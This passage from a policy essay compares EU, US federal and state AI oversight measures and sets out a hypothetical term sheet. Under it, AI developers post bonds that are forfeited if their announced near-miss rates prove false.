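The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the closest match to the contract's announcement. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, though they may use words rather than numbers. They also agree to report serious incidents, with deadlines that depend on the type of harm, and in many cases to let outsiders evaluate their models. The legal duties behind the code have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

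Independent audits could make these reports more reliable. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk and to report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations. Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own auditors, much as banks chose the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

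The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than any of these laws because it is voluntary and a company that ignores it owes no penalty. According to the Associated Press, six technology companies agreed under it to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

None of these arrangements ties a payment to a probability the developer has announced. A principal could use them to learn what a developer said and some of what happened afterwards, but the contract would have to set the payments.

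### An illustrative term sheet

These terms are a proposal, and the figures are hypothetical. The principal is a mutual insurer that developers must join. It covers incidents costing $100m, and an independent trustee holds the money. The outcomes counted are near misses, which again average one a year for a safe developer and four for a risky one. If one in twenty near misses becomes a $100m incident, the fair premiums are again $5m and $20m a year.

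With six near misses allowed over three years, as before, a truthful safe developer fails 3.4% of the time and a risky one posing as safe fails 95% of the time. At a discount factor of 0.95, three years of false announcements save the risky developer $42.8m, valued at signing. The smallest bond that deters the lie is about $45m if it earns interest at the developer's discount rate. The term sheet sets the bond at $60m to leave a margin for incidents that stay hidden. With that bond, a truthful safe developer expects to lose about $2m over the three years.

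| Term | What the contract provides | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | The developer states its expected rate of near misses per million tasks, which sets its premium | Regulators or courts punish the developer for admitting to a high rate |
| Outcomes counted | Near misses, one for each root cause, from the developer's logs and a sample of records held by customers and cloud companies | The developer can hide more than about 30% of them |
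| Test date | Three years after signing, plus six months for late reports | The managers who chose the announcement expect to leave first and keep their bonuses |
| Bond | A developer that announces the low rate deposits $60m with the trustee and loses it if it fails | The developer can't raise the money, or the government makes the trustee return it |
| Re-announcement | The developer announces again for each major model, or earlier if it finds a flaw | The new announcement cancels the test of the old one |
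| Exit | The trustee keeps the bond until it has tested the months covered, and treats a refusal to share logs as a failure | A bankruptcy court gives the bond to other creditors |
| Disputes | An investigator chosen and paid by the mutual decides what counts, within 90 days | The investigator depends on AI developers for other work |

The allowance has to change when the developer announces a new rate. If the developer moves from the low rate to the high one after eighteen months, the trustee tests those eighteen months separately and allows four near misses. A safe developer fails that test about 2% of the time and a risky one about 71% of the time, so the $60m bond is still large enough.

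Weil argues that multi-year policies are unnecessary, because liability insurers usually renew cover every year and reassess a customer after a major change. The cover in this contract could work that way too. But the announcement and the bond have to last the full three years, or the ratchet effect would return.

Of the seven terms, the outcomes counted are the most likely to fail, because most near misses leave no victim to report them. If a risky developer hid half of its near misses, it would fail the test only 39% of the time, and the bond would no longer deter it. The mutual would then need a bond of about $109m to deter that developer. Spending the money on finding the missing incidents would probably be better, because a larger bond also costs an honest developer more if it fails the test by chance.
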